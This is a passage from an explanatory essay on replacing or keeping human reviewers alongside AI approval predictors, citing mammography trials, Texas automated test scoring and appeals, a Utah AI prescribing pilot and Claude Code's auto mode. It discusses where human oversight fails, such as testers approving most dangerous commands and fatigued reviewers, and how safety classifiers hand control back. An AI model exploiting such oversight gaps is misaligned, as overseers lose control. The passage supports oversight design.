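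Results in mammography have been more encouraging. In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI support outperformed two radiologists without it. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists who didn't see its result. Examinations above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected them. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this worked better than conventional reading.

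Two differences probably matter. The radiologists were trained specialists doing their normal work, and in ScreenTrustCAD they formed their own view before seeing the AI's result. Showing reviewers the predictor's verdict first can sway them, so that their review is no longer an independent second opinion.

Adding a reviewer can even make the result worse. Suppose the routine reviewer in the running example rereads some of Y's decisions, has the final say on those, and makes mistakes independently of Y:

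| Arrangement | False approvals | False rejections | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y alone | 10 | 70 | 0 | $6,400 |
| Reviewer rereads what Y rejects | 32.5 | 1.6 | 160 | about $18,700 |
| Reviewer rereads what Y approves | 2.5 | 88 | 840 | about $15,600 |

Having a reviewer reread the rejections is common because it spares people from wrongful refusals. Here it triples the false approvals, since the reviewer approves a quarter of the bad outputs that Y had rejected. Having the reviewer reread the approvals instead prevents 7.5 false approvals but costs about $13,000. That is worthwhile only if a false approval costs more than about $1,730, so it makes sense to keep human review for high-stakes changes even when the predictor is more accurate than the reviewer.

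### Replacing part of the review

Organisations can also divide the work between the predictor and human reviewers. In spring 2024, Texas used its scoring engine on 9.7 million written answers and sent 28.2% of them to people. These included a random sample of about 10%, answers that looked unusual and answers the engine scored with low confidence. The human scorers didn't see the engine's scores, and their scores were final. The Texas Education Agency found that the engine performed poorly on the low-confidence answers, which suggests it was sending the right ones to people.

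The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 with the new system.

However, people didn't check the answers that simple rules automatically scored as zero, such as essays of eight words or fewer and essays mostly copied from the test. These rules covered nearly 16% of third-grade essays, and the random sample that people checked came only from the remaining answers. Most of the zeros may well be deserved, but an approval pipeline with automatic rules should include the outputs those rules decide in its audits.

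Some testing companies have instead added human review. In *PTE changes 2025*, Pearson announced that people would also mark the content of answers in 7 of the 22 question types in its English test. If the person and the machine differ, a second person decides. The machine still scores pronunciation and fluency, partly so that nobody judges a candidate's accent. In *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe another arrangement for the GRE, in which the machine's score is used to check the human one.

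A pilot in Utah reduces human review in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), describes an AI system from Nolla Health that can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

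This order makes sense because early mistakes never reach a patient, later ones are found soon afterwards, and sampling continues for as long as the system runs. However, the numbers are small for a riskier drug. If the physician finds no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. A team that copies the design should also require a maximum error rate at each stage, because reaching the 500th case doesn't show that the system is accurate.

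### What agreement can't settle

Even if a predictor and a reviewer make exactly the same mistakes, there may still be good reasons to keep the reviewer, because a person can do more than apply the standard. A reviewer can object that the standard itself is wrong, refuse to approve something legal but cruel, or explain a decision to the person it affects. A predictor trained on last year's verdicts keeps applying last year's standard until someone changes it.

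People may also reject a machine's decision however accurate it is. Carrie Griffith of the Texas State Teachers Association told The Texas Tribune that families and school staff wouldn't have confidence in the scoring engine even if it did its job properly.

Engineers can hand work to an agent more easily than they can hand over responsibility for it. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies that use Claude Code's auto mode. One of them, Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto, still checks each action by hand when the agent works on production infrastructure, and says he remains responsible for what happens. Engineers at the other two companies keep control of messages and code reviews that go to other people. These are satisfied customers interviewed for the vendor's own website, so their choice to keep some human review is stronger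 evidence than their praise.

The argument against keeping human review is that reviewers may not stop dangerous actions in practice. The testers in the Claude Code experiment could object, but they approved 86% of the dangerous commands. If a reviewer hardly reads the outputs, the organisation has someone to blame but nobody has more control. It may be better to make a manager responsible for the whole system, with the authority to set its limits, read its audits and switch it off.

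That second arrangement works well for code changes inside a company. It is less convincing when the decision affects an outsider, such as a student or a patient, who has no say in how the manager sets the limits. These people need a way to have a human decide their case.

Texas has an appeal process of this kind. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that schools and parents had asked for human rescoring of about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests. Nearly 6,200 of those scores, or 28%, changed. At one Dallas high school, rescoring moved seven students from failing to passing.

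The 28% isn't the engine's error rate, because districts mostly appeal results that look wrong and the original scorer was sometimes a person. An appeal can raise a score but can't lower it, so even random differences between scorers would produce some increases. The chief justice of the court that rejected a lawsuit over the scoring wrote that a rescore shows whether a machine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right.

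An appeal process also can't replace an audit of approvals, because students won't contest an undeserved pass. Access to appeals can be unequal. An unsuccessful appeal costs $50, and the principal of the Dallas school said few of its parents would risk the fee.

Even full automation needs some human verdicts. Scoring engines and many approval predictors are trained on human ratings. If people stop reviewing, the organisation loses its source of new reference verdicts and its practised reviewers.

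### A decision procedure

None of the four standards is enough by itself. For most approval predictors, it makes sense to first exclude the decisions that people must make, then set a limit on false approvals, then require the predictor to do at least as well as current reviewers on those errors, and finally compare costs. The extent of automation should depend on measured outcomes.

1. **List what a person must decide.** This includes anything that the law or a contract reserves for people, and actions that could cause damage the organisation can't repair. No agreement score should move an item off this list.
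2. **Write down the limits before testing.** In the running example, the 3% cut-off for automatic approval is a reasonable starting limit. Riskier types of output need lower ones.
3. **Score the predictor and the routine reviewers against the same panel.** The panel shouldn't know who gave which verdict. If the reviewers do badly, try giving them fewer and more important cases before concluding that a machine should take over.
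4. **Compare costs under pessimistic assumptions.** Use the upper end of the interval for the predictor's false approvals, and include at least one very expensive failure. If the predictor wins only under favourable assumptions, collect more data.
5. **Run it silently on live work.** People continue to decide while the team records what the predictor would have done. When Google's mammography AI ran this way at 12 sites, the new cases differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to reset its cut-off.
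6. **Hand over one type of output at a time.** Start with cheap, reversible decisions and high stated probabilities. Where possible, keep a random share under human review so that the team can compare outcomes.
7. **Name someone who can stop it.** That person needs the audit results, the authority to switch the predictor off and no bonus that depends on keeping it on. People whose work the predictor rejects also need a way to reach a careful reviewer.

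The team should agree in advance on the events that will bring human review back, because pausing an automated process is much harder once a deadline depends on it:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An audit gives strong evidence that bad approvals exceed the limit | People review that type of output until the predictor passes a new test |
| The latest audit is too old or too small | Automatic approval stops until a new one is complete |
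| The predictor's model or prompt changes, or a new agent produces the work | The predictor goes back to running silently |
| A new type of output appears | People review it until it has its own validation |
| One approved output causes serious, irreversible harm | Automatic approval of similar outputs stops at once |
| Careful reviewers overturn an unusual share of rejections | The team rechecks the cut-off and samples more rejections |

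Restoring human review helps only if the reviewers pay attention. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. By then the user may have been working for hours, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment performed worst at that stage. A team should therefore keep a few trained people who review regularly, limit how many cases they read in one sitting, and plant known defects in those cases to check that the reviewers still catch them.
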